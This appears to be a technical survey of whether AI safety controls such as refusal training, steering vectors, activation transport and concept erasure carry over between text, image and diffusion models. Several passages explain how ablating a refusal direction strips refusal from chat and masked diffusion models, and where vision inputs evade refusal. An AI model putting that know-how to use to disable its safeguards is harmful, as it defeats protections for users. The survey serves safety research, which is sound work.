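# Whether safety controls transfer across modalities and model architectures

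## What does it mean for a safety method to carry over?

Developers use several kinds of control to keep an AI model from producing harmful output. They train the model to refuse certain requests or to lose certain knowledge, they remove a concept from an image generator, or they alter the numbers a model computes while it runs. Researchers developed each control on one kind of model, usually a text model or a text-to-image generator. Chat systems now take in pictures, video and speech, some produce pictures as well, and many newer image generators use a different kind of main network. Researchers have to test whether a control still works after such a change, and the answer depends a good deal on what "still works" means.

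When a developer adds vision to a text model that refuses harmful requests, the model may not refuse as reliably when the harm is in an image. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, compared ten vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. When the harmful request was in the text, the models refused 79 to 99.6% of the time with no picture, and 68 to 99.5% with a harmful picture attached. When the harm was in the picture and the text was only a fixed, neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown, refusal ranged from 10% in one model to 93% in another. It rose again, to between 62 and 100%, when the picture contained harmful written text. Refusal therefore held up fairly well when the harm was expressed in language, but when the harm was purely visual, it held up in some models and hardly at all in one.

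### Three kinds of transfer

People say that a safety method "transfers" when any of three different things happens, and much confusion comes from running them together.

In *procedure transfer*, the same recipe works on a new kind of model after being refitted to it. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied one recipe for making steering vectors to four text models. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer and position, to change its behaviour. Raj computed new vectors for each model, and they worked best when added at layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2 and layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. The recipe carried over, but the experiment did not test whether the vectors themselves would.

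*Vector transfer* means that a direction learned in one model or modality works in another, either unchanged or after conversion by a fitted map. (A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, image, video or speech.) D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed a refusal direction from text prompts alone and applied it while the model processed pictures. In most layers of the three models they examined, this led to more refusals for unsafe pictures than for safe ones. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that directions taken from harmful text increased the models' tendency to refuse risky combinations of image and text that they had previously let through.

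*Effect transfer* occurs when training or editing a model with one modality's data changes its behaviour in another, without any intervention in the second modality. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited facts in models that produce both text and images. For example, they edited a model to call an apple blue, then requested a picture of an apple without naming the colour. The edits worked in up to 92% of cases in text, but the best combination of model and editing method reached 18.5% in images.

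A method can carry over in one sense without carrying over in the others. Raj's recipe ran on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but an activation is a list of 4,096 numbers in the first and 3,584 in the second, so a vector from one cannot be added to the other without some map between them. A working vector also doesn't guarantee that training will spread. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, found that vectors computed from text could steer the pictures a model made, whereas Gao and colleagues' edits failed to carry over to pictures. The models differ, but a simpler explanation is that Zeng and colleagues added their vector directly to the image tokens, the units from which the picture is built. An edit that changes a written answer has to affect those tokens through the model's own connections, and Gao and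 colleagues found signs that its effect arrives too weak or misaligned.

Procedure transfer can also occur without vector transfer. Further training on text changes weights that the model also uses for images, so it could alter behaviour on images through many small changes, with no single direction that could be extracted and reused. Vector transfer is fairly direct evidence that two modalities share some internal structure, so it bears on ideas such as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that different models converge on similar representations. Procedure transfer does not provide the same evidence, because it could occur even if the modalities shared no internal structure.

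### How the models are built

An *autoregressive language model* splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the running vector at every position. The model uses the final vector at the last position to compute probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Most of the controls discussed here change either the weights of those layers or the running vectors between them.

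*Vision-language models* commonly put two components in front of a language model, which is then called the "language backbone". An image encoder turns the picture into a set of feature vectors, and a projector converts these into the kind of vectors that the backbone normally receives for words. The backbone then reads the converted picture and the text as one sequence. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text model with 743 billion, by training only a projector of 50 million. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, was 56.8% with the pictures and 42.3% without them.

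Every weight in that backbone stayed the same, including any set by safety training, but the input had changed, so the safety training may not still apply. Lee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was 0.02 at the entrance to the backbone, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77. Image activations therefore start in a different region of activation space from text activations and gradually become more similar to them in later layers. Researchers call this separation the modality gap, and a control fitted to text activations may or may not work on image activations.

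*Audio-language models* have the same three parts. The survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) describes an audio encoder, an adapter that does the projector's job, and a backbone text model, which developers typically freeze or tune only lightly to preserve its language ability. Not every model is a finished text model with an audio or vision encoder attached. Li and colleagues tested ten models, four of which their developers describe as natively multimodal.

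*Text-to-image generators* work on another principle. The design behind Stable Diffusion comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, $z$. In training, the system mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into this grid to give $z_t$, and a denoising network learns to predict the noise from $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and an encoded prompt $\tau(y)$, by minimising

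$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2.$$

The generator makes a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. The denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid and expands it again, mainly using convolutions. The prompt enters through cross-attention, which adds a weighted mix of the text vectors to each position in the image at many layers.

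In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) replaced both the network and the training target. Their generator mixes image and noise along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, and a transformer learns the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, a scheme called flow matching. The transformer uses separate weights for text and image tokens but applies attention to them jointly, so the text vectors change from layer to layer in response to the image, whereas they stay fixed in the U-Net design. The transformer therefore has no exact counterpart to the cross-attention layers that some methods edit to block a concept.

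The text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, has changed as well. Stable Diffusion used CLIP, a fairly small model trained to match captions with pictures. *ImageTTS* (2026) describes FLUX.2-klein as using a Qwen3 language model instead, and the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes an image generator that uses a full vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL. An image generator can thus contain a model from a chat family. However, it uses that model's internal vectors and does not have it generate a reply, so a trained refusal has no obvious place to appear.

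*Unified multimodal models* generate both text and images. The models that Zeng and colleagues chose represent images as sequences of discrete tokens and use the same weights to predict text and image tokens. Other models use a different method for each, such as the one in *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), which uses next-token prediction for text and a flow-matching objective for images. "Unified" can also describe systems whose text and image parts share few weights. Even shared weights do not ensure that a model uses the same knowledge for text and images. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports a model that could draw well-known film posters but made more than seven times as many factual errors when describing them in words than when drawing them.

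*Masked diffusion language models* change the architecture but keep the modality. Such a model starts with an answer made of blanks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Some controls rely on left-to-right generation. D'Incà and colleagues, for example, steer only the first generated token because they reason that it largely determines the rest of the answer. It is less clear where to apply such an intervention when a model fills in many positions at once, or the last before the first.

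### The controls, and the arithmetic of steering

Refusal training is further training on harmful requests paired with refusals, usually alongside harmless requests paired with answers. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour while keeping the rest. Concept erasure changes an image generator so it no longer produces a chosen object, style or kind of content. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety in text-to-image models, lists the places where such methods act: the encoded prompt, the attention between prompt and image, and the network's parameters. Steering changes activations during generation without changing the weights.

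These differences affect which kind of transfer researchers can test. Steering produces a vector that they can test in another model or modality. Refusal training and unlearning change the model itself, so the natural test is whether its behaviour also changed in modalities that the training data did not include.

The usual recipe for a refusal direction is a difference between two averages. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sets it out in a standard form. Let $R$ be a set of prompts that the model refuses, $N$ a set that it answers, and $h(x)$ the activation at a fixed layer and position for prompt $x$. Then

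$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h(x), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

Adding the direction with strength $\alpha$ replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha\hat r$. Projecting it out, also called ablation, replaces $h$ with $h - (\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$, which removes only the part of $h$ along $\hat r$.

Suppose, in two dimensions, that the average activation is (3, 1) on refused prompts and (1, 1) on answered prompts. The difference is $r$ = (2, 0), which scaled to length one is $\hat r$ = (1, 0). Adding this direction with $\alpha$ = 2 to the activation of an answered prompt at (1, 1) moves it to (3, 1), the average for refused prompts, so we would expect the model to refuse. Ablating the direction, by projecting it out, moves a refused prompt from (3, 1) to (0, 1) and an answered prompt from (1, 1) to the same point. Ablation therefore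 erases the difference between the two prompts rather than turning one into the other. If later layers depended on that difference to decide whether to refuse, they can no longer do so.

The same example shows how a direction found in text can fail on images. Suppose images shift the first coordinate by 2, whatever they show. A harmless photograph that would otherwise be at (1, 1) is then at (3, 1), and along this axis it looks just like a request the model refuses. D'Incà and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 3, where both safe and unsafe images projected strongly onto the refusal direction.

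Even the recipe includes choices that depend on the model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reads the activation at the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-8B, but at the fifth-to-last token in Llama-3.1-8B. Other recipes replace the constant shift, for instance with optimal transport, which maps one distribution of activations onto another.

### From smiling faces to refusal

Researchers used vector arithmetic in image models well before anyone used it to steer a chatbot. In 2013, researchers showed that adding and subtracting word vectors captured some analogies, and by 2016 others could make the faces in an image generator smile by shifting its internal variables along one direction. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) recounted this history and applied the idea to the activations of language models. They passed "Love" and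 "Hate" through a model, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference while the model continued a new prompt. A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer, made GPT-2-XL bring up the subject in over 90% of its continuations, against about 2% without it.

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues applied the averaged version to refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing one direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues later found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for judging a request harmful from one for refusing it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for eleven sets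 of refusals and found them geometrically distinct, though steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Any one refusal direction is therefore one of several that could work, so if it fails to act on pictures, that is weaker evidence against shared structure than it might seem.

### Measuring whether a control works

For models that answer in text, the common measures are the attack success rate (the share of harmful test prompts that yield harmful output) and the refusal rate. The two need not add up to 100%, because a model that misreads a picture and gives a rambling answer has neither refused nor produced harmful output. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect poor image recognition as easily as good safety training. Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), for example, studies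 models that decline because the picture does not contain the answer.

A high refusal rate means little unless over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, stays low. D'Incà and colleagues define the ideal as a refusal rate of one on unsafe inputs and zero on safe ones. Adding images can easily increase over-refusal. In Li and colleagues' comparison of models, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 6% of harmless questions when they were asked alone and 42% when they were paired with an unrelated harmful picture.

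Image generators need other measures. For erasure, researchers count how often the unwanted concept still appears and check that the generator remains good at everything else. CLIP similarity compares CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the picture, and a higher score indicates a closer match. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares the statistics of image features in generated pictures with those in real ones, and a lower score is better. The two measures can disagree. Among the training variants that Esser and colleagues compared on ImageNet, one had a slightly better CLIP score than another (0.256 versus 0.253) but a much worse FID (80.4 versus 44.4).

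### Comparisons that a transfer claim needs

Suppose a steering vector derived from text makes a model refuse more harmful images. This could happen because the vector carries information about refusal, or because any vector of that length disrupts the model. Comparing it with random vectors of equal length helps distinguish these explanations, since random vectors can also change a model's behavior. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the target measure by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested. The intended direction still had a much larger effect than the random one, but a comparison with only the unsteered model would not have separated its specific effect from general disruption.

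*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) uses two stricter substitutes. One is a random direction drawn from the part of activation space where most of the variation lies. The other is a vector built from the original pairs of examples with the sign of each pair flipped at random. Flipping the signs keeps the data and the method of construction but is meant to remove the link to the behaviour. Some flipped vectors may still resemble the real one. Raj adds another strict substitute, random directions tuned to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. Across 109 settings in text models, the real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the effects of all three of Raj's kinds of control stayed near zero.

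The transferred vector also needs to be compared with one fitted on the target modality itself. Zeng and colleagues divide the steering success of a text vector on images by that of an image vector on images, and call the ratio recovery. In UniAR, one of their unified models, recovery averaged 84% at the middle layers. It reached 110% in Emu3.5 and 120% in Liquid because the image vectors in those models were weak, scoring 0.44 and 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.83 in UniAR. Recovery is therefore hard to interpret without the image vector's own score.

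Finally, researchers have to check what else the intervention damaged. Raj chose steering strengths that were expected to lower scores by no more than three percentage points on any of three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. On held-out data, 40 of 55 such settings kept the behavioural effect and stayed within that limit. The damage was larger on tests that had not been used to choose the strengths. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points on average, though the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. The direction of the steering effect could also change between tasks in the same modality. Vectors that raised hallucination on multiple-choice questions and vectors that lowered it both raised it slightly when the models wrote freely.

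## Does the same steering procedure work in different architectures?

The same steering procedure mostly works in different architectures, provided that researchers refit it to each model. The usual procedure compares a model's activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, then shifts its activations from one set towards the other. Versions of it have changed at least some behaviours in U-Net and transformer image generators, masked diffusion language models and recurrent language models. These designs differ much more in where to read the steering vector, which tokens to apply it to, and at what stage of generation it matters. A good part of the evidence concerns artistic style, topic or image quality rather than safety.

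### One recipe for text and pictures

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, applied one method, Activation Transport, to both language models and image generators. The method addresses a weakness of adding a constant vector, which shifts the average activation but leaves the spread unchanged. Activations on toxic and non-toxic sentences differ in both, so a constant shift can push activations to values that were rare in training.

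Activation Transport gives every coordinate of the activation its own slope and intercept. For one coordinate, let $a_{(1)}, \dots, a_{(n)}$ be its values on the source prompts (say, toxic sentences) and $b_{(1)}, \dots, b_{(n)}$ its values on the target prompts, each sorted from smallest to largest. The method chooses $\omega$ and $\beta$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \left(b_{(i)} - \omega a_{(i)} - \beta\right)^2,$$

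and the map is then $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$. Sorting pairs the lowest source value with the lowest target value, and so on upwards. The least-cost map of optimal transport uses the same pairing in one dimension.

Suppose the source values are 2, 4 and 6 and the target values are 1, 2 and 3. The best map halves each value, which gives the target values exactly. A constant shift subtracts 2, the difference between the averages, and gives 0, 2 and 4. The average is correct, but 0 and 4 lie outside the target range.

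A strength parameter $\lambda$ blends the original and the transported value:

$$T_\lambda(a) = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a).$$

A strength of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a strength of 1 applies the full transport. The strength of an ordinary steering vector has no natural endpoint, so researchers have to search for a good value on each model. Rodríguez and colleagues also fitted the maps one layer at a time, rerunning the model with the earlier maps in place, because changing one layer alters the next layer's input.

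In language models, steering at full strength worked well without tuning. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to 0.6% in Gemma2-2B and from 5.8% to 1.4% in Llama3-8B. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 points in Llama. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 21% to 26% in Gemma and from 25% to 33% in Llama.

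The slope contributed little to these gains. A version with only the constant shift, fitted in the same way, reduced toxicity as much as the full method and scored within a point of it on truthfulness. The slope helped more with setting the strength, $\lambda$. When Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma2-2B write about a chosen concept, the full method worked best near $\lambda = 1$, whereas the constant shift needed about 2.5 and a method based on a linear classifier needed about 5.

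In a language model, the method averages each activation over the tokens of the sentence. In an image generator, it instead averages over positions in the picture and then applies the map at every position. The maps were placed at the normalisation layers of SDXL, a U-Net, and at the outputs of most residual layers in FLUX.1-schnell, a transformer. Full strength again gave the strongest effect in both. In SDXL, the share of pictures that CLIP classified as having the intended style rose from about 12% to about 95%, while the pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt.

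The image experiments also tested unwanted concepts. Image generators handle negation badly, so a prompt that says a pink elephant is missing may well produce one. The maps for this test were fitted from prompts that asked for the elephant to the same prompts without it. They made the elephant appear less often and preserved the rest of the picture better than the classifier-based method did. The other concepts were white bears and gorillas, so the experiments showed that the procedure can suppress an object but did not test it on harmful content. Another method, which dampens individual neurons, had cut toxicity two- to threefold in the language models but produced only noisy pictures in the image generators.

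### Fitting the layers together, and deciding when to act

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, kept the slopes and intercepts but fitted the maps for all layers at once. Their method, LinEAS, minimizes the total mismatch between steered and target activations across layers, so the fit of each map accounts for its effects on later layers. With 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, it cut the toxicity of Gemma2-2B by a factor of 5.5. On that model and on Qwen-1.5B, it matched or beat reinforcement learning on the same sentences, even though the reinforcement learning used the test's own classifier as its reward. With an optional penalty that limits how many neurons are changed, LinEAS improved on earlier methods while changing 100 or 1,000 times fewer neurons. The method also steered style in image generators.

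These maps can still alter activations on harmless prompts. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds a small classifier at each layer that sets the steering strength for each input. When trained only to bring unwanted activations to the target, the classifiers set a strength near 1 for every input, so the training also penalises changes to activations that needed no correction.

For image generators, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*, found that linear steering often spoiled the pictures for harmless prompts. They combined a gate with a more flexible map. Let $z$ be the activations at one layer and $\bar z$ their average over tokens. The steered activations are

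$$z' = z + \alpha\, C(\bar z)\,\bigl(T(\bar z) - \bar z\bigr),$$

where $T$ is a small neural network and the gate $C$ is 1 or 0. One version of the gate opens only when $\bar z$ lies close to the centre of the unsafe activations, measuring distance relative to how widely those activations spread in each direction. The gate makes a fresh decision at each layer, because unsafe features may emerge only deep in the network.

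The neural network is meant to handle arrangements of activations that the linear methods do not reshape correctly. Chrabąszcz and colleagues showed these failures on artificial two-dimensional data. When the unsafe points formed a crescent, the linear map of Activation Transport shrank the crescent but did not straighten it. When they formed several clusters that had to move in conflicting directions, the linear methods scattered them, while the neural network moved each cluster to its own target. In real language models, Rodríguez and colleagues had found mostly single-peaked distributions, for which a linear map is adequate. But they looked at one coordinate at a time, which can hide clusters.

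Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the map on 2,300 pairs of similar prompts, such as one about growing lettuce indoors and one about growing marijuana. They tested it on Z-Image, a diffusion transformer, and on Infinity, which builds images autoregressively. The attack success rate fell in both, and image quality held up. This is more direct evidence for safety than the pink elephants, but it does not establish that real unsafe activations are as tangled as the artificial ones.

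### Masked diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model writes by filling in blanks, so it has no first generated token at which to steer. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) adapts the refusal-direction method that Arditi and colleagues used on ordinary chat models. The paper computes the direction from the prompt alone, in a single pass with no blanks to fill, and ablates that direction during generation to test whether refusal depends on it.

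The same procedure worked in both LLaDA models. LLaDA-8B-Instruct refused 97% of a set of harmful requests before the refusal direction was removed and none afterwards, and the share of its answers that a safety classifier rated harmless fell from 99% to 16%. In LLaDA-1.5, refusal fell from 98% to 7% and the harmless share from 100% to 19%. The classifier's ratings help rule out the possibility that the models had merely broken down, since a broken model would also stop refusing but its garbled text would probably be rated harmless. Because these experiments removed the direction and did not add it, they show that refusal depends on it, but not that a developer could use it to make such a model safer.

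In masked diffusion models, the direction could be read at more token positions than in autoregressive models. Chat models wrap each request in fixed marker tokens. In an autoregressive model, a token receives information only from the tokens before it, so the markers before the request have the same activations for every request, and the difference between the two averages there is exactly zero. In a masked diffusion model, every token can receive information from every other, and the early markers also carry information about the request. Ablating directions read from these markers reduced refusal to 4% and 6% in the two LLaDA models, close to the results for markers after the request.

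LLaDA writes an answer in blocks and denoises each block over several steps. Ablation had the largest effect during the first steps of each block, and ablating only during the first steps of the first block had about the same effect. Ablating only during the last steps did little. Intervening on prompt tokens also had more effect than intervening on answer tokens. A likely explanation is that the early steps, when most of the answer is still blank, determine whether the model refuses, much as the first word of a reply often does in an autoregressive model.

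A third model, MMaDA, refused only 26% of the harmful requests before ablation and 16% after. In LLaDA, only certain layers and positions yielded an effective direction, whereas in MMaDA, directions from almost any layer or position weakened safety. MMaDA's safety training may have been too light to produce a distinct direction, or almost any disturbance may weaken its refusals. Comparing these results with the ablation of random directions would help distinguish these explanations.

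Shnaidman and colleagues then reused the LLaDA direction without refitting it. A direction from English prompts cut refusal of Chinese requests from 97% to 1%, and one from Chinese prompts cut refusal of English requests from 86% to 3%. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an autoregressive model, the LLaDA direction produced no measurable change. They concluded that the representation of safety depends on the architecture. The result does not fully establish this, because there is no particular reason to expect two separately trained models to represent a concept along the same coordinates, even when their architecture is identical, and the experiment did not include a vector copied from another autoregressive model for comparison. Converting the vector with a fitted map would be a separate test.

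Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, studied when sentiment, topic and style emerge during denoising in four diffusion language models. They tracked these attributes using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features. In MDLM, topic features reached half their final strength after 2% of the steps, while sentiment features took 23%. In Dream, which its developers initialized from an autoregressive model, all three attributes emerged only in the last quarter of the steps. The early steps that control refusal in LLaDA may therefore be the wrong ones to steer in another masked diffusion model.

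Zhou and colleagues used these profiles to decide how strongly to steer at each step. In an idealised version of the problem, steering with strength $\alpha_t$ at step $t$ produces an effect $s_t\alpha_t$ and damages quality by $\tfrac12 c_t\alpha_t^2$. For a given total effect, the least damaging choice is

$$\alpha_t \propto \frac{s_t}{c_t}.$$

If two steps have equal cost ($c_t = 1$) but one is three times as responsive as the other ($s = 3$ and $s = 1$), a strength of 3 on the more responsive step and 1 on the other gives a total effect of 10 at a cost of 5. Using a strength of 2.5 on both gives the same effect at a cost of 6.25.

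In practice, Zhou and colleagues used the growth of the features at each step as a stand-in for $s_t/c_t$. On MDLM, this schedule steered single attributes about as strongly as constant steering, with classifier confidence at 89% for both. Perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text looks to another model, was 46 without steering, 60 with the schedule and 86 with constant steering. In comparisons at equal control across the four models, the schedule gave better text 82% of the time. Results from the simple method of subtracting averages varied more from model to model. Its vectors brought confidence to 96% in Dream and 97% in SEDD, but only from 35% to 53% in LLaDA, the family in which the same kind of vector strongly controlled refusal. So the method can work well for one behaviour and poorly for another in the same architecture.

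### Recurrent and state-space models

Transformers can access every earlier token, whereas recurrent models, including state-space models such as Mamba, keep a fixed-size summary called the state and update it with each new token. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) expected recurrent models to be easier to steer than transformers, because all information from earlier tokens has to pass through the state.

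"Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?" computed steering vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, and measured how far they shifted a model's choice between two written answers. It compared Mamba, a recurrent model with 2.8 billion parameters, with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same pretraining and chat data. The procedure needed no changes for Mamba, and steering worked best at the middle layers in both models. The effects were somewhat smaller in Mamba, where the probability of an answer changed by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in BTLM. Refusal hardly changed in either. Of two larger models, the recurrent RWKV-v5 responded less than the transformer Llama 2 to steering on refusal and sycophancy, but its response changed more steadily as the steering strength increased.

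Recurrent models can also be steered through their state. Paulo and colleagues subtracted one average state from another, as the usual method does with activations, and the resulting vector steered both recurrent models. The usual method adds a vector at every token the model generates, but in writing tasks they could add the state vector once, just before the reply, because the model carries its state forward. A state vector built from instructions to write in French and in English made the model write a story about dogs in French. Using state and activation vectors together gave only slightly more control than using one, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state.

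More recent work has pursued accuracy rather than safety. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for a layer where information must pass through a narrow set of parameters. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, this was layer 20. They multiplied activations in its recurrent block by 5 or by 2, depending on how much each one mattered to next-token prediction. This procedure amplifies what the model already computes, without contrasting wanted and unwanted behaviour, and it changed 590 of the layer's 768 components. They chose layers and components in the same way for each of seven state-space models and report an average gain of 8.27% over six benchmarks.

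The size of that gain is uncertain. Mohan and colleagues report the largest improvement for Mamba, 17.5%, on IFEval, a test of following instructions. But when they compared layers on the same test, steering layer 20 gave 72.5%, the same score as no steering, and steering neighbouring layers lowered it. This comparison is better evidence for the choice of layer than for the benefit of steering. The main evidence on safety behaviour in recurrent models is still the modest multiple-choice effects from 2024.

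### Diffusion transformers

Some steering methods for U-Net generators add their vectors to the output of the cross-attention layers. FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer, has no such layers, so *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers the text stream at the end of a block instead, mainly in blocks that keep text and image tokens in separate streams.

Their argument starts with a block that takes in text activations $X$, computes an update $R$ and passes on $X + R$. A superscript minus marks values for the prompt we start from, and a superscript plus marks values for the prompt we want to imitate. If we correct only the update, the block passes on $X^- + R^+$ instead of the intended $X^+ + R^+$, leaving an error of $X^+ - X^-$. Correcting the block's output leaves no error for a single pair of prompts, but the correction is only approximate when we use a vector averaged over many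 pairs.

SHIFT also keeps a separate vector for each token position in the prompt instead of averaging over positions. It steers the single vector that summarizes the prompt as well, which FLUX.1 uses throughout the network. A gate weakens the intervention when the prompt has little to do with the unwanted concept. A vector computed at the first denoising step worked as well at all later steps as vectors computed separately for each step.

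On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, steering FLUX.1-schnell reduced the number of exposed body parts found by a detector from 612 to 105, while general image quality barely changed (FID went from 31.6 to 31.9). The best method that edits the model's weights left 342. Steering's lead was much smaller on FLUX.1-dev, which generates images in more steps. There, steering reduced detections from 605 to 152, and the best weight edit reduced them to 173. When Konovalova and colleagues suppressed seven kinds of inappropriate content at once in FLUX.1-schnell, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 41% to 14%, but the pictures matched the prompts somewhat less well.

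FLUX.1-schnell is a distilled model, trained to produce in four steps what FLUX.1-dev produces in 28. Vectors computed on FLUX.1-schnell also worked in FLUX.1-dev without refitting, leaving 156 detections, compared with 152 for FLUX.1-dev's own vectors. Vector transfer therefore succeeded here, although it failed from LLaDA to Llama-3. The two FLUX models share an architecture, but their close relation through training may well be the more important reason the transfer worked.

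The best time to steer an image generator seems to depend on what one wants to change. *SteeringDiffusion* (Wu and Summa, 2026) kept the U-Nets of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL frozen and learned small adjustments to their activations to control artistic style. It applied these mainly in the late denoising steps, when texture and appearance are easiest to alter. Stronger adjustments steadily added more style and preserved less of the original content. A study of reinforcement learning found that the early steps matter more for other qualities.

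Developers use reinforcement learning to make image generators score higher on a reward for qualities such as legible lettering or appeal to human viewers. This training changes the weights, so it can alter the activations differently for every prompt. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the improvement depends on that flexibility. They froze the original model and added vectors to the outputs of its blocks, keeping each vector the same for every prompt and every token in a stream. They fitted the vectors to make the steered model's denoising predictions match those of the model trained by reinforcement learning. The vectors recovered 90.0 to 96.3% of the reward gain in six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in two video models.

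Averaging the difference in activations between the two models, which is closer to the usual method, did much worse than fitting the vectors. It recovered between 12% and 79% of the gain in the image models. For legible lettering, it recovered 21.5%, compared with 94.4% for the fitted vectors. So if an averaged vector fails in a new architecture, a different constant vector might still work there.

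A constant vector can have a different effect on each prompt because the frozen model processes it together with the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, image tokens attend to text and image tokens jointly. Suppose an image token with query $q$ gives a share $m$ of its attention to text, and steering adds the same vector $\delta$ to every text key. With $d$ the dimension of the attention head, the new share $m'$ satisfies

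$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\; e^{\,q\cdot\delta/\sqrt{d}}.$$

The result depends on the query $q$, which depends on the prompt. In cross-attention, where image tokens attend only to text, the same shift raises every score equally and cancels out in the softmax. Consistent with this, adding a constant at the input to the keys recovered none of the gain in Wan2.1, a video model that uses cross-attention. A steering site that works in one architecture can therefore be useless in another because of how attention is computed, regardless of what the two models have learned.

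Meral and colleagues confirmed that steering affects the image through the text stream by making image tokens read an unsteered version of that stream. Only 20.5% of the gain in lettering and 10.5% of the gain in viewers' preference remained. Vectors applied only to the text stream, during the early steps and in the pass where the generator sees the prompt, still recovered 89.5% and 73.7% of the respective gains from reinforcement learning. SHIFT also acts on the text stream, but for a different reason.

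Constant vectors did less well when developers had fine-tuned a model on examples of something it could not previously draw. For six fictional people, the vectors recovered 68 to 83% of the gain in likeness. An equally small set of weight changes that could respond to the input recovered more. Meral and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly steers a generator towards what it can already do. None of their eight models had learned to avoid unsafe content, so their work did not test whether such safety training also amounts to a constant shift.

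## Do concept-erasure methods work on newer image, video and audio generators?

Concept-erasure methods mostly work on newer image generators if researchers choose again which weights to change. The training target of one early method works on newer designs almost unchanged, but methods that edit a single component of Stable Diffusion lose much of their effect there. Erasure also works to some extent in autoregressive and video generators, while research on audio generators has barely begun. These methods count as successful if the generator stops producing a concept when prompted for it, which is a weaker result than the word "erasure" suggests.

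### Two founding methods

Gandikota and colleagues introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, in 2023. It builds on a trick that makes image generators follow prompts closely. At each denoising step the generator predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. ESD reverses the difference and trains the result into the weights. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, makes both predictions for a concept $c$ and the empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the target is

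$$\epsilon_{\text{tgt}} = \epsilon^*(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\bigl[\epsilon^*(z_t, c) - \epsilon^*(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr].$$

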